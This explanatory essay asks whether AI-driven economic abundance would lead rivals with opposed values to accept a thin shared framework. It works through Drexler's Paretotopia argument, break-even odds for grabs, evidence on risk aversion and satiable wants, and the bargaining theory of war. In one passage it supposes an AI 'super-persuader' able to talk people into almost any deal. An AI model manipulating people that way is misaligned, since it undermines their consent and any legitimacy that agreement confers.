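# Would AI-driven abundance make it easier for people with different values to agree?

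## What the abundance argument claims

In the debate over how humanity should govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the abundance argument holds that AI will expand resources so far that groups with opposed values can each get most of what they want. Those groups will then accept a short set of shared rules instead of fighting over whose values prevail. The best-known version of the argument comes from a conference talk by the engineer Eric Drexler, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018). The talk described futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer to the present, and Drexler calls the reachable ones "Paretotopia". He restated the case in August 2024 in an article with the same title in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

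Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) made a related argument earlier, without assuming abundance. It argued that agents with different values who compete for power may all do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting a winner-takes-all contest. Drexler adds the claim that a huge expansion of resources makes compromise much more attractive.

### Why the terms matter

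For most of history, nobody could make a political settlement permanent, because rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and institutions drifted from their founders' purposes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) might remove those limits. A dominant government could write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. The government could then give the AGI control of police and military machines, store copies of it in several places so that no single attack could destroy it, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Two rival states could bind themselves by treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

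The essay's author isn't confident that this will happen, but he expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Unlike the loser of an ordinary election, a party that loses a decision of this kind may never get another chance, so it has a strong reason to resist before the decision takes effect. Whoever writes the terms therefore has a practical reason, as well as any moral one, to look for terms that opponents could accept. Few people have looked for such terms, and Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* notes that almost no one has set out a positive vision of life after superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every domain). One difficulty, according to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an Effective Altruism Forum post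 surveying such visions, is that people agree more readily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing.

### An inheritance that grows

Suppose two families have to divide an estate of $100,000. Every dollar one family gets is a dollar the other doesn't. Economists call this kind of situation zero-sum.

Then a lawyer finds an old share certificate, and the estate turns out to be worth $100 million. Both families can now get more than they expected last week, so the situation is positive-sum. An even split would be a Pareto improvement on any division of the old estate, meaning that at least one family would be better off and neither would be worse off.

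The families still have something to fight about, because dividing the $100 million is as zero-sum as dividing the $100,000 was. Drexler concedes this, and he opens his 2024 article with the point that the incentive to grab weakens even though the division stays zero-sum.

It would weaken because resources have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. A family's first $50,000 clears its debts, while its fiftieth million buys something it would hardly miss. Some values are also satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can meet them almost fully. A woman who wants a paid-off house, an education for her children and a well-kept family grave can have all three for perhaps $2 million.

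Other values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. Her cousin plans to spend every dollar on saving children from malaria, and to him the fiftieth million is worth as much as the first, as long as there are children left to save. Self-interested values can also be linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Convergence and Compromise* that a person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items.

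This distinction determines who settles and who fights. Suppose the families could go to court, where the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing. Nothing is then the fallback, meaning what a party is left with if there is no agreement or if an attempt to take more fails. The woman with $2 million of wants should accept half of the enlarged $100 million estate even if she has a 90% chance of winning in court, because the second $50 million adds almost nothing for her and she would run a 10% risk of losing everything she cares about. If the total is *T*, a settlement offers her cousin a share *s*, and he has a probability *p* of winning, he compares *sT* with *pT*. The total cancels, so the size of the estate doesn't affect his choice. With a 60% chance of winning, he refuses an even split whether the estate is worth $100,000 or $100 million.

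Suppose the families do settle. Their agreement might let each spend its own share as it likes, bar them from suing each other, and require both to pay for the grave's upkeep. It would not specify which religion the grandchildren should grow up in. Such an agreement is a thin framework, a short set of shared rules that leaves most questions of value to each group. When groups with different values each live as they see fit within such rules, the result is a pluralist settlement.

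### The argument step by step

Scaled up from two families to the whole world, the argument runs like this:

1. AI multiplies the resources available to humanity many times over, soon enough to matter for decisions people are making now.
2. Most of what people want has diminishing returns.
3. So a modest but secure share of a far larger total is better, for nearly every party, than a fight for all of it.
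4. So conflicts between values, which looked zero-sum, become positive-sum.
5. So a thin framework, under which each group pursues its own values with its own share, can win near-universal assent.

No single author makes the argument in exactly this form. Drexler supplies most of the first three steps. The last two also draw on writers more concerned with moral disagreement than with resources, and the links between them deserve some suspicion.

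The argument starts with a prediction about how much production will grow and how soon. Drexler gives about 3.5% a year as the typical rate of global growth. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion would take roughly two centuries, too long for anyone negotiating today to care about. His argument works only if the parties consider the whole expansion in what is in effect one decision, and believe it will happen. A general who dismisses AI-driven plenty as science fiction has the same reasons to fight over a sea lane as before.

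Whether AI will deliver growth on this scale is a large, separate question, but a reader can assume it will in order to test the argument. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) do the same in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, where they assume that superintelligence arrives and that growth rates rise several orders of magnitude above today's, and ask what would follow. This assumption also makes the test more demanding, because if the argument fails even when everybody gets rich, no economic forecast can make it succeed.

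Steps 2 and 3 are about preferences, but they also involve an estimate of risk. Drexler argues that "greed brings risk", because a party that reaches for everything provokes opposition it could have avoided and may lose what it has. It is harder to say how far diminishing returns extend. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which at a 5% real return would yield $800 billion a year, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or some 6% of that income. They take this as a weak sign that greater wealth won't by itself shift spending towards altruism. The figures are weaker evidence about whether the very rich have run out of things they want to buy, since a billionaire who had might still keep the money for control or rank.

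Abundance could also undermine the claim about diminishing returns. As people grow richer and satisfy their satiable wants, a growing share of their unmet wants will be linear. The woman with the $2 million list, for example, may discover once she has everything on it that she also has a cause she wants to support. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

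Step 4 extends the argument from conflicts over resources, covered in step 3, to conflicts over *values*. This works only where the conflict over values is really a conflict over resources. Bostrom and colleagues give an example where it is. Their hypothetical planner cares mostly about giving consumers cheap meat and only slightly about animal welfare. In a poor society she permits factory farming because the alternative costs too much. As society gets richer the cost matters less, and at some level of wealth even her slight concern is enough to make her discourage factory farming, so growth settles a moral dispute without changing anyone's mind. Bostrom and colleagues add that good enough meat substitutes would remove the conflict altogether.

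But Bostrom and colleagues generalise only to values that meet little or no direct opposition and compete with stronger ones only through resource constraints. Many moral disputes don't meet that condition. A believer who thinks blasphemy should be forbidden everywhere has an external preference, a preference about how other people live, and a bigger budget for his own community does nothing to satisfy it. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that a framework built on resources captures "only one facet of a complex reality". Extending the argument from resources to values therefore requires a further premise about what people's values are like, which the economics doesn't provide.

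Step 5 is the claim that people would agree to the framework and, by implication, that their agreement would make it legitimate. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats "abundance aligns incentives" as a description of why cooperation might emerge, and liberal pluralism as a view about which norms should govern coexistence. The two are compatible, but the first doesn't entail the second. If abundance aligns incentives, little enforcement is needed, because people would gain little by fighting. A framework of rights, however, needs an enforcer. The paper points out that if every group is to be free to leave any community, some authority has to guarantee that freedom, and nobody can be free to leave that authority. Someone has to lock in even a thin framework, or at least make it very hard to change.

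Agreement among the parties may not be enough to justify a deal. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided person or group into almost any deal. If such systems existed, everyone's signature on a treaty might be evidence only of the drafter's skill. A deal can also affect people who were never consulted. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk from it. They conclude that fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. Governments and AI companies could therefore reach a settlement that benefits all of them and still owe her something.

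### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the argument is that abundance removes some reasons to fight, and the strong version is that it makes nearly everyone willing to sign an agreement.

Drexler makes both claims. In the 2024 article he mostly defends the weak one, writing that prospects of greatly expanded resources "can reduce incentives for greed and conflict". He concedes that even if competition for resources vanished, its effects on human affairs would persist indefinitely. In the 2018 talk he goes further and calls for policies that would seem acceptable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires while also making the rural poor well off. He imagines having draft agreements ready for when governments see what AI can do, but he adds that the parties must have done years of preparatory work and must be able to build defences that threaten nobody.

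The weak version is a comparison, so it can be true in a world that still has wars, provided they are fewer or smaller than they would have been without the growth. The strong version sets a threshold, and a few refusals can break it if the people refusing hold enough power. It also depends on how each party's share compares with what it could get by refusing, which the word "Paretotopia" tends to obscure. A party may reject a future that is far better than the present for everyone because it expects to do better still by holding out. In the inheritance case, a family with a strong legal claim compares the offer with what the court would award, not with how poor it was last week. Moorhouse and MacAskill accordingly stress that the outcome of any bargain depends on what would happen without an agreement.

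### Three objections, and what could count as evidence

Critics raise three objections to the strong version. Positional goods, which people value for having more or better than others, stay scarce at any level of wealth, because only one family can be the richest in town. People with sacred values, commitments they refuse to trade for money or other material gain, may not be swayed by a bigger offer. And people might fight over cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that an advanced civilisation could reach, since a group with linear values will want another galaxy however many it already has.

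Nobody has watched a society grow a thousandfold in a generation, so all the evidence is indirect. A formal model can show that peace follows from a given utility curve and given odds of winning a fight, but not that anyone's preferences fit that curve. Political philosophers can work out which disputes would outlive scarcity, though we can't infer from their arguments how many people would join those disputes or how much they would risk.

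Experiments get closer to causes, because an experimenter can raise the stakes and hold everything else constant. But the sums are tiny compared with the wealth the abundance argument envisions, and the experiments are brief. Researchers can survey ordinary people in many countries about whether they would rather be rich or richer than their neighbours, but respondents are choosing between imaginary lives, and most have never been rich. Data on whole populations cover real growth and real wars, but much else changed as countries got richer, from schooling to the reach of the state, and it's hard to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of wealth.

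Treaties over unclaimed resources are the closest real examples of the kind of agreement the abundance argument predicts, because rival governments signed shared rules about things none of them yet owned. It is harder to tell from a treaty whether they signed because there was plenty for everyone, or because nobody could reach the resources yet and signing meant giving up nothing.

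## Drexler's model of a thousandfold expansion

Drexler's diagrams show two parties, A and B, who divide everything there is between them. The parties could be people, companies or states. One axis measures what A has and the other measures what B has. At the start the total is one unit, so every possible division lies on a straight line from "A has it all" to "B has it all", and either party can gain only if the other loses.

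Then the total grows by 50%. The line moves outwards, and at some points on it both parties have more than before. But B could still lose a lot, as Drexler pointed out in his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If each party started with 0.5 and A now takes 90% of the new total, A ends up with 1.35 and B with 0.15, which is 70% less than B had before.

Drexler next redraws the picture on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 takes as much room as going from 10 to 100. The scale also serves as a rough measure of utility, meaning how good an outcome is for the party that gets it. If utility is the logarithm of resources, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. In the talk he adopts this "for illustrative purposes", and at 50% growth it barely changes the picture.

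A logarithmic scale also has room for a thousandfold expansion, where the ranking of two greedy outcomes reverses for B. At 50% growth, B does better if A takes all the gains, leaving B with its original 0.5, than if A takes 90% of the total. At a thousandfold, taking all the gains still leaves B with 0.5, but taking 90% of the total leaves B with 100 units, which is 200 times what it started with. The two outcomes are equal for B at fivefold growth, because 10% of 5 is 0.5. Beyond that point, B gains even if A takes 90% of the total. On the diagram, "Paretotopia" is the region where both parties gain enormously.

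Drexler gives two reasons why A would hold back, since B's gains don't explain this. First, seen from the starting point, the step from half of a vastly larger total to 90% of it looks small compared with the step to half. Second, he argues that trying to grab more would provoke conflict, and that the expected gain from the grab is negative once A takes this into account. The 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives "global destruction" as an example of what the conflict might lead to, and makes the whole effect conditional on the parties understanding the prospect in advance.

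Drexler's argument relies on the growing importance of information as well as on satiable desires, since one person can use information without leaving less for anyone else. He concedes that the desire for status limits the effect of abundance and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

### How sure would A have to be?

Drexler's diagrams don't include probabilities, so they can't show what chance of success A would need for a grab to make sense. The calculations below are this report's own, based on his set-up.

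A and B start with 0.5 each, and the total grows to *K*, so *K* = 1.5 means 50% growth. A can accept an equal split, which gives it *K*/2, or try to take 90% of the total. The break-even chance is the chance of success at which A does equally well either way. A higher break-even chance makes the settlement safer.

Start with logarithmic utility. Moving from 50% of the total to 90% gains A

ln(0.9*K*) − ln(0.5*K*) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

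*K* has dropped out, so the bigger share is worth the same to A in a world of 1,000 units as in a world of 1.5. In Drexler's diagram, this gain shrinks only relative to the gain from growth with an equal split, which is ln *K*, or 0.41 at 50% growth and 6.91 at thousandfold growth.

Whether that comparison should matter to A depends on its fallback. Suppose a failed grab wipes out the growth and puts A back at 0.5. Then A is staking ln *K* to win ln 1.8, and the break-even chance is

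*p* = ln *K* / (ln *K* + ln 1.8).

To prefer fighting to settling, a government would need about a 41% chance of winning at 50% growth, 80% at tenfold and 92% at a thousandfold. A government with a two-in-three chance would therefore fight over the 50% expansion and settle over the thousandfold one, which is what Drexler wants to show.

If the growth survives the failed grab and A ends up with 10% of it, the share it had intended for B, then A risks losing ln 5, the difference between half and a tenth, to gain the same ln 1.8. The break-even chance of success is ln 5 / ln 9, or 73%, whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. At either level of growth, a government would settle if its chance were two in three and fight if it were four in five.

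This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Economists describe how fast extra resources lose their value with a figure called relative risk aversion, usually written γ. A party with linear values has a γ of 0, logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, and higher figures mean that value falls off faster. If γ is the same at every level of wealth, utility has the form

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with the logarithm filling in at γ = 1. Multiplying every outcome by *K* then multiplies every utility by the same factor, *K*^(1−γ), or in the logarithmic case adds ln *K* to each. Neither change can reorder A's options, any more than converting all the prices in a shop from dollars to yen can change which item is cheapest. So as long as γ is constant and every outcome is a *share* of the total, including the outcome of failure, the size of the total has no effect on A's choice.

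The same calculation works for other utility functions. The table gives A's break-even chance under each fallback, with a row each for linear utility, logarithmic utility, and *c*/(*c*+1), which levels off towards 1 without reaching it.

| Utility | Failure returns A to 0.5, *K* = 1.5 | Same, *K* = 1,000 | Failure leaves A 10% of *K*, *K* = 1.5 | Same, *K* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
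| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% | 73% | 73% |
| Levelling off | 39% | 99.9% | 67% | 90% |

With linear utility, even the loss of all the growth raises the break-even chance only to 56%, and a larger expansion would not raise it further. Someone who wants resources without limit will therefore risk a thousandfold expansion on odds only slightly better than even.

With the levelling-off curve, growth makes a settlement safer under both fallbacks. At *K* = 1.5, a failed grab that leaves A with 10% makes it so poor that every bit counts. At *K* = 1,000, 10% is 100 units, which gives A 99% of the maximum possible utility. A would risk about 0.008 of utility to gain about 0.0009, so it would need a 90% chance of success. But these amounts are so small that a mild taste for winning, an old grudge or a mild dislike of bloodshed could outweigh them. Once material wants have levelled off this far, whether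 A fights depends mostly on things that aren't in the model.

Abundance itself therefore makes A more peaceful only if a failed grab would destroy the growth or A's wants level off. Ordinary logarithmic diminishing returns aren't enough.

### What a failed grab costs

Drexler's later writing relies on the risk of losing the growth. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the value of a larger share with the shared interest in realising the expansion "vs. risking its loss". Losing the expansion corresponds to the fallback of 0.5, and including that risk makes the argument much stronger than the diagrams alone do.

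A footnote there states the claim more exactly: with logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains and a single large move, the marginal utility of capturing a greater share of the gains diminishes. Taken literally, this is wrong. Taking 90% of the *gains* instead of half makes A better off by 0.24 units of logarithmic utility at 50% growth and by 0.59 at thousandfold growth, so the advantage of the larger share increases. It shrinks only as a fraction of what A would gain from an equal division, and that fraction matters only if A could lose the growth.

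*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) assigns payoffs to two rival powers. Each gets +95 if both cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets +100 and the loser gets −100, so a power would need a 97.5% chance of winning before it preferred the contest. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from the −100. If the loser kept a modest share of the abundance and scored +80, the break-even chance would drop to 75%, even though the winner would still get +100.

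The gap between 95 and 100 favours the argument because it is smaller than a logarithmic scale would give for a thousandfold expansion. Measured from the starting point on that scale, half the total is worth 91% as much as the whole after a thousandfold expansion, and reaches 95% only when the total has grown by a factor of 2^19, or roughly 520,000. Drexler calls the matrix stylised and includes security in the payoffs, so his figures needn't match the logarithmic ones. He also notes that the small difference is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

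For a war between nuclear powers, −100 may be a fair guess at what losing would mean. Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a state which believes it is losing the race, rightly or wrongly, may see a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. A grab that ended this way would destroy the growth and much else.

But the worse a war would be for the loser, the less abundance does to prevent it. Suppose a failed grab leaves A with 0.05, a tenth of what it had at the start. With logarithmic utility, the break-even chance of success is already 80% with no growth, and it rises to 82% with 50% growth and 94% with a thousandfold expansion. A prudent government would avoid such a war in a poor world too. Abundance makes the biggest difference to conflicts in which the loser ends up about as well off as it is today.

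Many grabs are also less destructive than a war. A company might tie up the key patents, or a state might register claims to the best asteroids before others arrive. If the attempt fails, the company pays damages or the state gives up some claims, and the factories keep running. A's fallback is then a share of the larger total, and the 73% applies however large that total is.

Most real cases probably fall in between. If a failed grab has a one in ten chance of wiping out the growth and otherwise leaves A with 10% of the total, the break-even chance of success with thousandfold growth is 78%. If the chance of wiping out the growth is one in two, the break-even chance rises to 88%. The argument therefore gets stronger as A comes to believe that a failed grab is more likely to wipe out the growth.

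A's odds of winning matter as much as its break-even chance. In *Don't Bet the Future*, Drexler argues that no state can have high, justified confidence of winning an AI race. Even experts disagree about what current AI systems can do, and states know little about what their rivals have built or stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. No one can be confident that this uncertainty will lift, either.

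If he is right, no honest planner could be confident enough of winning to meet a break-even chance of 92%, and probably not one of 73% either. But a slight lead could be enough to meet one of 50%. The argument also depends on planners being honest, and the uncertainty that should make a general cautious can also let him believe what he likes. Drexler accepts that one side might eventually get so far ahead that everyone could see who would win, but he considers that dangerous in itself because of what the losing side might do.

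### How fast do wants level off?

Abundance could also make agreement easier if people's wants level off, and there is some evidence on this. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. The estimates come from an equation that links how households spread their consumption over time to the returns on their savings. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they put the mean γ at 1 in economics and at 2 to 7 in finance.

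A γ of 1 is logarithmic utility, so Drexler's choice of curve is reasonable. Of the values from 1 to 7, however, it is the one at which abundance helps his argument least. With a fallback of 10%, the break-even chance is 73% at a γ of 1, 90% at 2 and over 99.9% at 7. People at the upper end of that range would almost never gamble for a bigger share, but they would be just as cautious if the total had barely grown.

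When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and the difference in utility between having half the total and having 90% of it shrinks as the total grows. A fixed harm from fighting, such as the horror of sending people to be killed, would eventually outweigh that difference. When γ is exactly 1, the difference never shrinks. Whether γ is 1 or 2 is therefore crucial to the argument, and published estimates fall on both sides. Those estimates also come from people adjusting their spending by modest amounts, so they are weak evidence about anyone whose wealth had grown a thousandfold.

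Asking people directly how much they want covers a far wider range. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their "absolutely ideal life". As the researchers explain in ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life?*, respondents chose among imaginary lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The odds were the same for every prize, so choosing a smaller one did not improve their chance of winning.

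Anyone who always prefers more money to less should take the $100 billion, but most people didn't. In 86% of the countries, a majority settled for $10 million or less. This is close to the test Drexler's argument calls for, since people had to judge enormous sums directly from their present circumstances. The result suggests that many people's wants stop altogether, rather than just diminishing, at a sum that a thousandfold expansion would easily supply.

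There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The money was imaginary, and a respondent might turn down $100 billion because it seems greedy or because the life that comes with it sounds exhausting. The question was also about a person's own ideal life, which leaves out what states and movements want resources for. Finally, the share of respondents who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, and those people tended to value power, success and independence. They are probably more common among the leaders who would negotiate a settlement than in the general population, though Bain and Bongiorno didn't sample leaders.

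Wants might also grow as people get more. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that they do, using American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, including a holiday home and a second car, they owned and which they wanted. He found that as incomes rose, people kept wanting about two more goods than they had. If that held for a thousandfold expansion, wants that look satiable today would not be satiable once the expansion had happened.

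In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain describes reanalysing the same data with Bongiorno. They included all the respondents, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups, and they used people's stated incomes instead of education, which had stood in for income in some of his analyses. In this reanalysis, richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial share had none. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want. Bain replies that nobody raised this objection to Easterlin's work, and that only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money when asked directly.

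Still, the reviewers have a point, because someone who owns everything on a list drawn up in the 1970s may want things nobody thought to include. The reanalysis helps Drexler's case by weakening the evidence that wants always keep pace with income, but it can't show how much people would want in an economy a thousand times larger.

### One great leap, or many steps

Drexler himself notes the problem with logarithmic utility in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He considers a person who receives $100,000 a year. In one scenario, she either stays at that income or goes up to $200,000. In the other, she gets either $100 million or $200 million. A logarithmic curve gives both differences the same value, ln 2, but most people would be far keener on the first doubling. He concludes that a utility function that ignores context is unrealistic over such a range, and that how much an improvement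 matters depends on a person's situation when she considers it. He therefore makes it a condition that decision-makers face a single step rather than a series of small ones.

This concession means that the curve in his diagrams doesn't by itself support the conclusion he draws from them. His reply relies on two other claims, one about how people judge large gains and one about how the growth will arrive.

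The example of the two doublings doesn't settle how people judge gains. A context-free curve can also reproduce it if it bends more sharply than the logarithm. With a γ of 2, the first doubling is worth a thousand times as much as the second, regardless of how much the person currently has. So the intuition may show only that wants level off.

Standpoint may matter, though. The best-known theory in which it does is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people value changes from a reference point rather than their total holdings, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, by Brown, Imai and colleagues, covers 607 estimates of how heavily losses weigh relative to gains, drawn from 150 articles. The average was 1.955, according to the summary in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman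 and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), so a loss counts for about twice as much as an equal gain.

Loss aversion favors a settlement only if A has something to lose. If A measures gains and losses from its current 0.5, then after a thousandfold expansion even a failed grab that leaves it with 10% of the total is an enormous gain, from 0.5 to 100, so loss aversion doesn't apply. Suppose A values each gain by its square root, a mildly flattening curve chosen for illustration. The break-even chance of success is then 64% at tenfold growth and 62% at a thousandfold, so a larger total makes A, if anything, slightly bolder.

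If A already thinks of its half as its own, dropping to a tenth is a loss, which counts double. With logarithmic values, this raises the break-even chance from 73% to 85%. The rise is the same whatever the size of the total, so the extra caution comes from expecting an equal split, not from abundance. That is a decent reason to get the parties used to the idea of an equal split early.

There is evidence that reference points shift even when the money is real. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied contestants on a television game show who chose repeatedly between a sure offer and an unknown prize. Their choices depended heavily on what had already happened in the game. They became less averse to risk both when their earlier expectations had collapsed and when the game had gone better than expected.

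Drexler is right that people's current position affects how they gamble over large sums, but the study offers little support for his view on timing. If leaders behave like the contestants, a government several years into an AI boom, already richer than it expected to be, would be more willing to gamble than it was before the boom. The comparison is limited, though, because contestants play for themselves, with no rival who might retaliate and no cabinet to persuade.

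The reply's claim about how growth arrives may be its weaker part. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published by Forethought, predicts that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be a single leap in historical terms, but the paper expects the people living through it to face consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession", including decisions about races to grab resources beyond Earth.

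The 92% break-even chance applies only if A has to stake the whole expansion at once. Dividing the expansion into stages lowers the break-even chance considerably. A thousandfold expansion is about 17 successive expansions of 50% each. If A loses only that stage's growth when a grab fails, the break-even chance at each stage is 41%, and this holds for a patient A that cares only about the final result. With ten doublings instead, it is 54%.

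Drexler could answer that a conflict at an early stage would also put all the later growth at risk. That would restore most of the caution at the beginning, when nearly all of the thousandfold expansion is still to come. The caution would then decline as the growth arrived, until at the last stage A had only the final 50% to lose and the break-even chance was back at 41%.

### Writing the agreement before anyone wants it

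The prospect of a thousandfold expansion can restrain only people who believe in it, and Drexler's talk was largely about how to get people to believe in it. The difficulty, as he saw it in 2018, was that the technologies governments found credible did not overlap with those that physics and engineering allow. Officials planned for business as usual, which he called track one.

Drexler proposed a second track, after the diplomatic term "track two", which refers to unofficial talks where people can explore what their governments aren't ready to say. Participants wouldn't have to believe in superintelligence. They could discuss more moderate scenarios that raise many of the same questions: widespread automation instead of production at the limits of physics, very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system, and asteroid mining instead of the resources of whole planets.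 If the policies they drafted suited both the moderate and the extreme scenarios, governments could file them as contingency plans. When reality eventually gave "a hard shove" and discredited the business-as-usual plans, the drafts would be ready, and each government would know that the others knew about them too.

The stand-ins make these conversations possible, but they also weaken the incentive under discussion. An official who believes in cheap solar power and better robots expects growth closer to 50% than a thousandfold. By the logarithmic calculation, a grab would break even for her at about a 41% chance of success, even if she thinks failure would wipe out all the growth. B's belief in thousandfold growth doesn't help if A doesn't share it. Until the shove comes, the drafts need some other attraction, such as avoiding the damage of a war.

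Drexler's more recent essays rely less on persuading governments beforehand. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that analysts can prepare options that their leaders need not endorse until circumstances demand it. *Don't Bet the Future* allows for a "late pivot", in which states compete militarily for a time and then turn the same industries and expertise to defensive weapons and verification. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler suggests that a state that sees the advantage of a deal could press a reluctant rival towards it, preferably by warning of the dangers of the race rather than threatening punishment.

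Others have begun to write agreements of this kind. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, describes a proposal centred on a joint AI regulatory regime between the United States and China. In its scenario, the American government comes to support the idea in the late 2020s, when it realises that it has no control over events as long as the race continues. The government acts out of fear of losing control, which would be just as strong a motive if nobody expected to get rich.

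If two states put off switching from competition to cooperation, they may wait too long, and nobody can know in advance when it will be too late. The longer they compete, the more time one of them has to pull ahead. Once its leaders believe their chance of winning is above the break-even point, they will expect to gain more by competing than by accepting the agreement already drafted.

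## Why rivals may still fight over a growing total

A government that expects to win a war may still accept a deal if its rival offers more than an even split. With a 60% chance of winning, for example, it may turn down half of the total but accept 65% of it without a fight. But governments sometimes go to war even when both would gain from a deal.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out to explain why rivals fight. Suppose A and B are disputing a total of one unit, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both of them as a war. The width of this range equals their combined losses from the fighting itself, so such a split exists whenever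 fighting causes any losses.

Deals that benefit both sides exist even when the total isn't growing. Poor rivals have always had such deals available and have often fought anyway, so a shortage of mutual gains can't be what causes wars. Abundance makes the gains larger, but whether that prevents a fight depends on what was keeping the rivals from making a deal.

### Hidden strength

One reason rivals may still fight is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have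 ruined it. Russia kept refusing real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy, since a company that proved its lead by revealing a new training method would give that lead away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

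Growth can make disagreements about relative strength more dangerous. Suppose A thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a war, while B thinks A's chance is 60%. If the total is one unit and war would cost each side 0.1, A wants at least 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.7, so they can still settle. If the total grows a thousandfold and the costs of war stay the same, A wants at least 649.9 and B will concede at most 600.1, so no division is acceptable to both.

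That calculation assumes that each side values every unit equally and that the losses from a war don't grow with the total. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything for each side, the losses grow too, and the two sides can still make the deal. Diminishing returns also make a deal more likely, because if B would hardly miss the last hundred units, it would rather concede too much than risk a war.

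Hidden strength can't explain every war, though. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After several years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do.

### Stakes that nobody can split

Rivals may fight when they can't divide what they both want. Two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne, and two countries can't both be the first to build superintelligence. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because the parties can usually compromise by paying each other, taking turns or drawing lots.

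Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes never rule out a deal. War is already a kind of lottery, but one that damages the prize. If one side has a 60% chance of winning a territory by war, both sides do better by drawing lots with the same odds and leaving the territory intact. The problem is that the loser of the draw can still go to war. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

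*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also mentions lotteries as the standard answer when two groups claim the same holy site, but says nobody has worked out in any detail how to set one up and enforce it. On Powell's account, the entire problem is how to set up and enforce the lottery.

### Promises that a shift in power would break

A promise is harder to believe when the party making it is about to become much stronger. Suppose A and B divide a total of one unit every year, and a war would permanently reduce that total by a fifth. They are equally strong now, but next year A's new AI systems will raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%.

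A war today would give each side an average of 0.4 a year, so both prefer an even split, which gives each 0.5. Next year, however, A could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by force, so it will demand at least that much, leaving B with at most 0.28. B can foresee this, so if it cares enough about the long run, it does better by attacking now, even if A offers it everything A has this year.

Powell's general condition for very patient states is that B attacks if

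Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. Here 0.32 exceeds 0.2. Neither side has misjudged the other, and neither enjoys fighting. As Fearon points out, B doesn't even need to fear an attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger.

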